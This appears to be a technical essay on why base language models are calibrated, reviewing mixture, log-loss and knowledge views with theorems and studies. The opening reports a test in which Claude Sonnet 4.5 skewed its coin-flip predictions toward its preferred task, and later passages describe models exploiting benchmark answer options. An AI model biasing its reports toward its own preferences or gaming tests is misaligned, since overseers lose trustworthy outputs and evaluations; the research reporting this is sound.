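They also leave open how closely post-training resembles a Bayesian update. They discuss a strict version, in which a fine-tuned model is still a pure predictor with revised weights, and consider it somewhat too strong. One reason is a test in which a person flips a coin to choose between two tasks, and the model predicts how the coin lands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a much higher probability to the side that led to its preferred task. In one case, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model behind it typically gave each side about 50%. The test used 50 variants and swapped which task went with heads, so a general preference for the word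 "heads" can't explain the difference.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of post-training to reconcile with this view. *how does reinforcement learning affect models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the intuition that supervised fine-tuning makes a rude persona less likely to appear without erasing it, but argues that reinforcement learning does more than select among personas. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says it is highly uncertain whether RLHF leaves a predictive model intact.

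The biggest question Marks and colleagues leave open is whether the Assistant's character fully explains an AI assistant's behaviour. The possibilities range from a network that is like a neutral operating system on which the Assistant runs to one that has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. They also allow that post-training can teach new abilities, and that a model can fall out of character or simulate a character badly. The last point makes the theory harder to refute, because they can attribute very unhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a limited model playing a human-like role poorly.

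### How calibration enters the argument

Suppose a context has two possible sources, which would continue with "yes" with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The first source's correct weight is $w$, but the model gives it $w'$. The model's probability for "yes" then differs from the true frequency by

$$\bigl[w'a+(1-w')b\bigr]-\bigl[wa+(1-w)b\bigr]=(w'-w)(a-b)$$

In the spelling example, a model that gave British writers a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4 would predict a British spelling at the first opportunity with probability 0.578, while the actual frequency is 0.392. The gap of 0.186 is the error in the weight (0.2) times the difference between the two sources' rates of British spelling (0.93). On a reliability diagram, the point would fall far below the diagonal.

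If a model gave one source more than its share of weight, its probabilities would differ from the observed frequencies. In base models these differences tend to be small, both on held-out text and on lettered multiple-choice questions, which suggests that they don't favour particular sources very much. The loss of calibration after post-training is consistent with this, since post-training is designed to favour one persona.

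This inference is reconstructed from premises stated by people who hold the mixture view, but the main published versions of the view don't use measured calibration as evidence. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the training distribution perfectly, so calibration on that distribution follows from their assumption. Simulator theory rests on the incentive that log loss creates. Andreas comes closest to a frequency check when he counts the articles of each type, but he presents the counts as evidence that the network infers authors. Marks and colleagues use the coin test to examine what post-training changes, and they include the base model's 50% only as a comparison.

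The formula also shows that the reconstruction needs sources that disagree. If they agree, then $a=b$ and the gap is zero however wrong the weights are. Good calibration on an exam question is therefore no evidence about the weights if every plausible writer of the answer key would give the same answer. One forum commenter has described a more direct test, which is to have a base model continue a story many times and count how often an event happens. The commenter expected these counts to be calibrated if the details in the prompt were representative and the stories in the training text weren't biased towards certain endings.

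## The view that calibration is only a by-product of log loss

Wrong weights on sources would make a model miscalibrated, but so would many other faults. Miscalibration from any cause raises the log loss. If calibration is only a by-product of log loss, almost any well-trained base model should be calibrated, even if its probabilities are still far from the frequencies in its training text.

### Why miscalibration is easy to remove

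Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on many questions, and the answer is "yes" for 70% of them. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 for every one of these questions lowers the average loss and requires no new knowledge about any particular question.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove a general version for yes/no predictions. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability of "yes" on input $x$, let $y$ be the outcome, and let $\kappa$ be any function that maps probabilities to probabilities. The model is perfectly calibrated if and only if, for every $\kappa$,

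$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,f(x))\bigr]\le\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,\kappa(f(x)))\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is log loss or any other loss that only the true probability minimises. The proof is short. If the model is calibrated, a share $v$ of the inputs with $f(x)=v$ have the outcome "yes", so $v$ is already the best single number for that group. If it is miscalibrated, the share differs from $v$ in some group, and replacing $v$ with the actual share lowers the loss.

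Local loss optimality is the property that no adjustment from a given set would lower a model's loss. In this theorem the set contains every possible remapping of the probabilities. That is still a much weaker requirement than matching the true distribution. Write $p(x)$ for the true probability of "yes" and $r(x)$ for the share of "yes" among all inputs that get the same prediction as $x$. The model's divergence from the truth then splits into two parts:

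$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,f)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,f)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r)\bigr]$$

A remapping can remove the first part completely, but it can't reduce the second, which comes from giving the same probability to inputs that really differ. The second part shrinks only as the model learns to tell those inputs apart, which can take all of training. This fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, who found that next-token calibration error in the Pythia checkpoints they tested levelled off early while accuracy kept rising.

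A neural network can't apply every conceivable remapping, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gentle ones. Here a remapping shifts each logit by at most 4, and the shift can't change faster than the logit itself. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in log loss that such a shift could achieve, and let $S$ be a smoothed measure of calibration error that is zero only under perfect calibration. Then

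$$2S^2\le G\le 4S$$

If no gentle shift could save more than 0.0002 nats, for example, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

Small errors also add very little to the loss, because the error is squared in this formula. When the true frequency is 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.154 nats, but a prediction of 0.72 adds only 0.001. By this argument, models should be roughly calibrated, but there is less reason to expect the last few hundredths of error to disappear.

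### When the argument fails

Minimising log loss doesn't guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample using logistic regression, where the logit is a linear function of the input. Half of the data points have the label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have the label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A smooth logistic curve can't match these steps. At an input of 0.9, the best-fitting curve gives label 1 a probability of about 0.79, although the true probability is 0.5. Remapping the predictions would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't represent the remapped curve.

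Deep networks can represent many such remappings with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers of a leading model would already have added those layers if they noticeably improved the loss. They also conjecture that the usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, would find such an easy improvement on its own. Their formal result covers training that minimises squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the network's complexity. If a gentle remapping adds at most one unit of complexity, the calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Some researchers believe that gradient descent implicitly penalises complexity in a similar way, but nobody has identified the exact complexity measure.

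This all concerns loss on new data, so it doesn't cover the overfitted image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Large language models often see each training text only once, which keeps their training loss close to their loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise. This is a good explanation of why two kinds of network trained on the same loss differ so much in calibration, and it doesn't involve mixtures.

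### From single tokens to written answers

Remapping the probabilities of a few tokens is enough to correct miscalibration on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When the model writes out an answer, it never outputs the total probability of all the wordings of that answer, so there is no single number to remap. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to this case.

A collapsing function $B$ assigns every possible response to a class. A semantic collapsing function puts responses with the same meaning in the same class. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.2, "The capital of France is Paris" 0.1, and various sentences naming Rome the remaining 0.3. After collapsing, Paris has 0.7 and Rome has 0.3. The semantic confidence is the probability of the top class, here 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence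 of 0.7, the top class is right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues then prove that, for any collapsing function, this kind of calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality for a particular set of adjustments. Each adjustment changes the probability of a response $z$ to a question $x$ as follows:

$$p'(z\mid x)\propto\begin{cases}p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c(x))}&\text{if }z\text{ is in the top class}\\ p(z\mid x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

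Here $c(x)$ is the semantic confidence and $\tau$ is any function from confidences to numbers between −1 and 1. Suppose the model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7. Setting $\tau(0.7)=-0.44$ multiplies the probability of every response in the top class by 0.64. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the confidence is 0.6 and the loss is 0.023 nats lower per question.

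The rest of the argument is partly conjecture, because Nakkiran and colleagues assume that base models are close to local loss optimality for every adjustment that is easy for them to learn. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) partly supports this assumption. It considers networks with $n$ nodes whose squared loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible at that size. For all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$, every such network is multicalibrated, with error at most $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, on all the groups of inputs that a network with $k$ nodes can pick out.

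The proof relies on building one network on top of another. If a small network can find a group on which a larger one is miscalibrated, attaching the small network to the large one and correcting the predictions lowers the loss by more than $\alpha+\varepsilon$. But the lowest possible squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it can fall by $\alpha$ or more only a limited number of times. With $k=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.01$, there are at most 100,200 unlucky sizes, about 0.1% of all sizes up to 100 million. The result extends to log loss and doesn't require the network to be close to the true distribution. However, it covers only the best networks of each size, and Błasiok and colleagues say it doesn't currently apply to gradient descent.

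The remaining step is to work out which adjustments are easy to learn. Lowering the probability of every answer that means "Paris" requires changing the first token, before the model has written any answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted model's next-token probabilities are proportional to

$$p(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\,\bigl[1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

where $g_i$ is the probability that the response will end up in the top class if the model writes token $z_i$ next. In the Paris example, the token "Paris" has $g_i=1$, so its probability is multiplied by 0.64. "Rome" has $g_i=0$ and keeps its factor of 1. An opening such as "The", which leads to Paris 70% of the time, gets a factor of 0.75. A small circuit can therefore make the adjustment if the values of $g_i$ are available. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but being easy to learn is a further claim, which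 they don't prove.

Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the classes. The model doesn't need to know which answer is correct, so researchers can check this condition without an answer key, even though measuring calibration requires one.

### Tests on base models

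Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K, at school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard). Each prompt had five worked examples, which led the model to answer in a few words or in a full sentence. For the math problems, they also used a third style of prompt that led the model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought).

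For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and grouped the responses by meaning. If 35 of the 50 gave the same answer, the semantic confidence was 0.7. They grouped math answers mostly by simple text matching and used a second language model to group factual answers. Fifty samples give only a rough estimate for any one question, since an answer with a true probability of 0.7 will often come out at 0.64 or 0.76, but each dataset had up to 10,000 questions.

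Base models were well calibrated on full-sentence answers as well as short ones. Their calibration depended little on model size, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. This is expected if calibration depends on how well a model can predict its own answers rather than on how much it knows about the subject. The theory does not predict good calibration after RLHF or DPO, and many models trained with these methods were miscalibrated.

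Chain-of-thought made the base models underconfident on math. When a model reasons through a problem 50 times, some attempts go wrong, usually in different ways. The most common answer might appear in only 30 of the 50 responses, for a confidence of 0.6, yet such answers are almost always right. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that the model can't predict its final answer before it has finished reasoning, so it can't correct its confidence. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter can't be the cause.

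They also tested the explanation more directly with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a LoRA adapter for each of the three answer styles on GSM8K. Each adapter was trained to give final answers in the same proportions as the original model, given only the question. They then measured the KL divergence between the adapter's distribution and the original model's on 2,000 held-out questions. The original model was well calibrated where this divergence was low and less well calibrated where it was high.

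This comparison has only 15 points, all from one model family and one dataset. Most of the points with high divergence are chain-of-thought cases, which could be miscalibrated for reasons other than the divergence. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are more informative, because they involved no reasoning and still had high divergence and high calibration error. But that is a single case, so the comparison of answer styles across many models is stronger evidence than the LoRA test.

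The theory also applies only when the questions resemble the training distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, to fail this condition, so they would not be surprised by miscalibration there. Kadavath and colleagues had found that their largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were lettered. Either result is compatible with the theory, which makes it harder to test on unusual questions.

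### Calibration at one threshold and the errors it implies

Kalai and colleagues give a similar argument with an even weaker notion of calibration. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $\hat p$ the model's distribution over whole texts, and divide the plausible texts into valid ones and errors. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Their measure of miscalibration is

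$$\delta=\bigl|\hat p(A)-p(A)\bigr|$$

If 80% of the texts the model generates are in $A$, but 70% of the training texts are, then $\delta=0.1$. In principle, estimating $\delta$ takes only a sample of training texts and a sample of generated ones.

Now multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the probabilities still sum to one. The loss changes by

$$-p(A)\log s+\log\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

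The slope of this expression at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. In the example the slope is 0.1, so making $s$ slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. Training that reaches a local minimum should therefore bring $\delta$ close to zero, provided the model can approximate this rescaling.

Requiring $\delta$ to be zero is a weak test, since a uniform distribution passes it. A uniform model gives every plausible text a probability just below the threshold, because there are more plausible texts than errors. The set $A$ is then empty, so it has probability zero under both the model and the training data. ECE is a stricter test because it compares confidence with results at many levels instead of one.

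Even this weak form of calibration implies a lower bound on how often the model produces errors. Kalai and colleagues consider the task of telling valid texts from errors in a half-and-half mixture by the probability the model assigns to each text. They prove that the share of errors in the model's output is at least twice the model's error rate on this task, minus $\delta$ and a term that is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

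They apply the idea to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model has to have seen it. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often a new prompt will concern a person who never appeared there at all, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. In their idealised setting, with $N$ training examples, at least 99% of the time

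$$\text{error rate}\ge\text{share seen once}-\frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

For birthdays, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is 364. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction for $N$ lowers this minimum to about 8% with a million examples, but only to about 18% with 100 million.

A base model that makes no errors must therefore be miscalibrated. A program could avoid errors by answering from a database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but that reply would be far more common in its output than in the training text. The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when the data does contain them.

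The birthday example also shows that a model can be calibrated while being far from matching continuation frequencies. For a person it has never encountered, the model can do no better than give each date a probability of about 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated over many such people. But the training distribution in this setting puts all of its probability for a date on the correct one, so the model's divergence from it is 5.9 nats on each such question. The model spreads its probability over 365 dates because it doesn't know the birthday, not because writers disagree about it.

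### How much evidence calibration gives about mixtures

Calibration is therefore weak evidence that a base model matches continuation frequencies, and weaker still that it keeps a faithful mixture. Suppose a model that matches frequencies is certain to look calibrated on some benchmark, and a model that doesn't match them has a 90% chance of looking calibrated anyway. Good calibration then raises a 50% credence in matching to only 53%. But bad calibration would count heavily against matching if the benchmark's questions were typical of the training text and its answers were reliable.

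The spelling example from the mixture view shows why good calibration is weak evidence about the weights. Giving British writers a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4 made the first prediction 0.578 when the frequency was 0.392. Training could make this prediction perfectly calibrated by correcting the weight. It could also do so by leaving the weight at 0.6 and lowering the model's rate of British spelling for British writers from 0.95 to 0.64, since 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.392.

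Semantic calibration also tests only the top class. If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.7, the test doesn't depend on how it divides the other 0.3, which would usually include the answers of less common sources. Full calibration would require the frequency of every class to match its probability, given the model's whole distribution over classes. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect their mechanism to produce this, because the corresponding set of adjustments is too large for a model to learn efficiently.

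### Many tests at once

Supporters of the mixture view can reply that log loss pushes a model to pass far more than one calibration test. The collapsing function can group responses in any way, such as by meaning, tone or the kind of writer who would produce them. A model that was fully calibrated for every grouping, within every context, would have to match the training distribution exactly. The multicalibration theorem already covers every sufficiently large group that a smaller network can identify. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly describe calibration as one measure of how close a model is to its pretraining distribution.

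Cao and Vempala (2025) give the strongest version of this reply in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. Their theorem concerns distinguishers, which are yes/no tests applied to a context and the next $k$ tokens. A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs "yes" on the model's continuations and on real ones, averaged over contexts from the training distribution. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss can produce a model on which no distinguisher below a chosen size has an advantage greater than a chosen $\epsilon$.

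The proof again shows that if a model fails a test, its loss can be lowered. If a distinguisher has an advantage of $\alpha$, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags, in blocks of $k$ tokens, reduces the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ nats per token. A slightly larger network can make this correction. So if moving to that larger size lowers the best achievable loss by less than $\epsilon^2/4k$, no distinguisher has an advantage of $\epsilon$ or more against the best model of the smaller size. With $k=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. The loss starts at the logarithm of the vocabulary size and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of sizes can fail this condition. A starting size chosen at random from a large enough range therefore meets it at least 90% of the time, and the training procedure never needs to find or use a distinguisher.

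This covers behaviour that ordinary calibration tests miss. In the two-question survey, for example, a very simple distinguisher can detect the model that blends the writers, because 42% of its surveys contain a pair of answers that no writer gives.

But the advantage is an average over all contexts, so the guarantee is weakest for rare sources in rare contexts. If such a survey starts at only one position in a thousand, the distinguisher's advantage falls to 0.00042, which a guarantee with $\epsilon=0.1$ does not rule out. The theorem's bound on model size grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.0004 multiplies the bound by about 4 billion. However, this is only an upper bound, and the real incentive is larger than the theorem's minimum, because using the first answer to predict the second would reduce the loss by 0.611 nats per survey, or about 0.0006 nats per token.

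The theorem also assumes recurrent networks and exact minimisation of the loss at each size, whereas today's large models are mostly transformers and training only approximates the minimum. The guaranteed model may take exponentially long to run, which Cao and Vempala believe is unavoidable for some distributions. For example, if a text gives a large number followed by its prime factors, a small program can check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them is thought to be intractable, so a real model would fail this test however long it trained. The underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found with chain-of-thought is a less extreme case, in which correcting the probabilities requires the result of a computation that the model hasn't yet done.

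The reply therefore gives good reason to expect base models to match many features of their training text, especially common features that are easy to compute. How far they also match the weights of different sources depends on which tests real models pass. Nakkiran and colleagues used questions with a single reference answer and grouped responses by the meaning of the answer. They did not group responses by the kind of writer who would have produced them, although their definition of a collapsing function would allow it.

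## The view that calibration reflects what the model knows

On a third view, the probability a model gives an answer is its degree of confidence about the world, rather than a prediction about text. A model that gives "George Washington" a probability of 0.9 is 90% sure that this answer is correct, and good calibration means that the model has a good sense of what it knows. The main support for this view comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who started with multiple-choice questions and then asked base models about their own answers.

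### Asking a model about its own answers

The model first answers a question in its own words, at temperature 1. The researchers then put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability the model gives to "(A)", which they call P(True). They tried this on trivia, arithmetic, school math problems, Python programming and LAMBADA, a set of passages with the last word missing.

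When the prompt contained no worked examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It still noticeably separated the 52B model's right answers from its wrong ones, which is possible because a score can rank answers well without being well calibrated.

With 20 worked examples in the prompt, P(True) became reasonably well calibrated. The examples mainly improved calibration and did less for the AUC, so P(True) already tended to rank correct answers above incorrect ones without them. The examples came from the same test, so they presumably indicated how often answers of this kind are right. This suggests that P(True) is partly a prediction of the next label in a list of graded answers. The ranking depends on what the model knows about the subject, but the examples determine how that ranking is converted into probabilities.

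Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them improved the results further. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for programs and worked math solutions. One likely reason is that the samples show how much the model's answers agree. An answer that appears four times out of five is more likely to be right than one that appears once, and semantic confidence relies on the same fact.

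Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more accurate than the models' answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. But P(True) doesn't purely measure a model's insight into its own state, because the prompt doesn't indicate who wrote the proposed answer, and samples from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model did the judging. A model that assigns a wrong answer enough probability to write it will probably also rate it as plausible when judging it.

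### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". They added an extra output to the network for this estimate and fine-tuned the whole model with a cross-entropy loss.

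The 52B model learned this well for trivia, with an AUC of 0.864 for separating questions it usually got right from the others. Transfer to other tasks was uneven:

| Test | AUC after training on trivia | AUC after training on the first four tests |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

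Calibration transferred worse than ranking. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low values to almost every LAMBADA question. Its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

The estimate, P(IK), rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it was 18% without an article and 78% with a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, although the training questions had come without articles.

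Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for any model by comparing two 12B models with the same architecture. They pretrained model A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it plus a larger set of lower-quality web text. On the 650 trivia questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Part of the estimate is therefore specific to the model, but the differences are small, at five to seven percentage points.

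Even that difference could come from the fine-tuning, since each model was trained on its own record of right and wrong answers. So the researchers also trained each model on the other's record. Model B predicted its own results better than Model A did (an AUC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted A's results equally well (both 0.863).

P(IK) is weaker evidence about pretraining than P(True) because it requires fine-tuning. It shows that a pretrained network contains information from which a little training can extract a useful estimate of whether the model knows an answer. But that training rewards accurate probabilities for exactly this question, so the argument from log loss would lead us to expect good calibration on trivia. In the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, calibration doesn't even require a model to know which answers are correct.

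### Why an imitator of people could be well calibrated

In 2023, forum users debated how a base model could be well calibrated when it learns by imitating what people write, since people are often badly calibrated themselves. The debate began when dynomight (2023), in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, asked GPT-4 for probabilities on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60–75% of the time.

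A commenter replied that post-trained models have poor calibration, whereas base models are sometimes perfectly calibrated. dynomight suggested that log loss makes a model's single-token predictions calibrated and that this carries over to the percentages it writes. Another commenter, Sune, objected that a percentage is itself a token, so the model's percentages should be only as good as the forecasts in its training text. justinpombrio added that if people always rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, base GPT-4 would too.

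The objection is right about written percentages. If people write "90%" about events that happen 75% of the time, a perfect imitator would write "90%" in the same places, and its forecasts would be overconfident by 15 percentage points. Its next-token probabilities would still be perfectly calibrated, since "90%" would follow each context as often as the model predicted. Predicting "75%" instead would raise its loss.

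OpenAI's calibration curve for GPT-4 uses the probabilities the model assigns to answer letters, not written percentages. The people who wrote the answer keys never stated probabilities, and each may have been certain of the answers, so their calibration doesn't matter. The uncertainty is the model's, because it can't work out every answer.

A study of small models illustrates how differently written confidence can behave. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median written confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Calibration improved with size only because accuracy rose towards this fixed level. If a model always writes 90%, raising its accuracy from 50% to 80% cuts its calibration error from 0.4 to 0.1, even though it is no better at recognising its mistakes. (The effect of post-training on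 stated confidence is a separate question.)

### Answer keys and common belief

One remaining puzzle is that people are often wrong and overconfident, so a model that predicts their statements shouldn't always be calibrated about the truth.

Exams hide this difference, because the usual continuation of an exam question is the correct letter. Let $t$ be the probability that B is correct, given everything the model has learned, and suppose that a share $e$ of answer keys are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other three letters. The probability that the key says B is

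$$t(1-e)+(1-t)\frac{e}{3}$$

With $t=0.7$ and $e=0.02$, this is 0.688, which is the probability from a model that predicts the key, compared with 0.7 from a model whose output is its confidence in the fact. No published reliability diagram could distinguish the two, so calibration on ordinary exams supports frequency matching and the knowledge view equally.

P(True) has the same limitation. Kadavath and colleagues describe it as the model's probability that an answer is correct according to accepted truth, meaning according to humans, and they say their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what humans say. The two views make different predictions only where common belief is false.

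Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions of this kind, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the model's training distribution. A model that learns that distribution better should produce more of them. They tested GPT-3 at four sizes and judged its answers by hand:

| GPT-3 size | True | True and informative | False and informative |
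|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3B | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7B | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175B | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

The first column makes the decline look larger than it is, because it counts answers such as "I have no comment" as true, and the small models gave more uninformative answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly. The larger models gave informative answers to more questions, but nearly all of the additional ones were false. A human participant gave true answers 94% of the time.

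The largest model scored low partly because of how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They discarded draft questions that it consistently answered correctly, and this filtering produced 437 of the 817 questions. On the other 380, which they didn't filter, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.284 for the largest. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, truthfulness rose with size in every model family. The larger models' extra falsehoods were therefore mostly specific to misconceptions, as frequency matching predicts. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) likewise classifies the result as unwanted imitation of misinformation in the training data.

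Someone who holds the knowledge view could reply that the models had come to believe the misconceptions, as many people do. GPT-4 is evidence against this. OpenAI reports that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after RLHF, while RLHF made little difference to its exam results. The simplest explanation is that the base model already had many of the facts but didn't give them as answers. (OpenAI didn't check whether TruthfulQA questions had leaked into the RLHF data, so some of the gain may have another cause.)

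GPT-3 175B's truthfulness also depended on the prompt, with 58.1% of its answers true when the prompt encouraged truthfulness and 12.5% when it encouraged falsehood. Most of the gain from the truthfulness prompt came from uninformative answers, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% without it to 21.4% with it. This weakens the case that the prompt gave a knowledgeable character more weight.

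TruthfulQA is good evidence that base models imitate common errors, but none of these results measures whether the models' probabilities match the errors' frequencies in the training text. Lin and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable next token, so a model that gave a misconception a probability of 0.51 and the truth 0.49 would give the false answer every time. They also didn't count how often each misconception occurs in the training text.

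### Showing the options

Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version. They computed the probability of each reference answer separately, without listing the alternatives in the prompt. Most models did worse than chance, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. This scoring depends on wording as well as belief, because a short, familiar sentence is more probable than a long, careful one. Kadavath and colleagues give a similar reason for not expecting calibrated responses when the prompt doesn't show the options.

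Anthropic's models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the question listed lettered answer options, and in that format their accuracy also didn't fall with model size. When the options were hidden, an earlier Anthropic model had shown the same decline with size as GPT-3, unless it was given extra training to make it helpful and honest. The format therefore seems to determine whether common errors or correct answers get more probability, although nobody has published both tests on the same Anthropic models.

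Frequency matching explains both results, since misconceptions are rarer in answer keys than in casual answers. The knowledge view explains the result with visible options, but it needs the further assumption that a model's answer to an open-ended question doesn't express its confidence about the fact. With this assumption, the two views are nearly the same. On both, the model knows which answer is correct and uses this knowledge when the context calls for a correct answer.

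Visible options also provide clues unrelated to the facts. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reports that a simple decision tree can reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. One weakness is that several wrong options may be paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out is often right. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without visible options and found that reasoning models are especially good at using the options themselves to find the answer.

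TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reports that nearly all models do better on this version than on the old one, and concludes that the extra options weren't helping models much. But guessing is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with the old five or six, so this comparison is weak evidence. According to *judging by the cover*, a logistic regression can also distinguish the new version's true answers from its false ones without the question, using six surface features that include negations, hedging and length. A model could therefore be well calibrated on TruthfulQA partly because it has learned which surface features true answers tend to have.

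A model can also have low calibration error when its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses base models to correct the confidence of their post-trained versions. On TruthfulQA, this cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 29.9% to 6.2%. But the corrected confidence had a Brier score of 0.253 and a log loss of 0.701, slightly worse than the 0.25 and 0.693 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would score. The lower ECE is therefore not evidence that the base model knows which answers are true.

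Results from newer base models don't settle the question either. Lin and colleagues, who created TruthfulQA, say that scores now seem to improve with the size of base models, although they are unsure whether this holds when models write their own answers. Base models still score well below post-trained models with similar general abilities. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a report on DeepMind's Gopher models, gives an early example of improvement. On a BIG-Bench task about misconceptions, the models with up to about 1 billion parameters scored 47–50%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 56.0%. Larger models may have learned more facts, but Lin and colleagues note that Gopher's developers also filtered its training text heavily towards scientific sources. If models match frequencies in their training text, a corpus with fewer misconceptions would also lead to better answers.

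### A corpus that is half wrong

The two views are easier to separate when the researcher controls how often each answer appears. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

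$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum covers every error the generator could have produced for that problem. A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, and one that gives extra probability to the correct answer scores higher.

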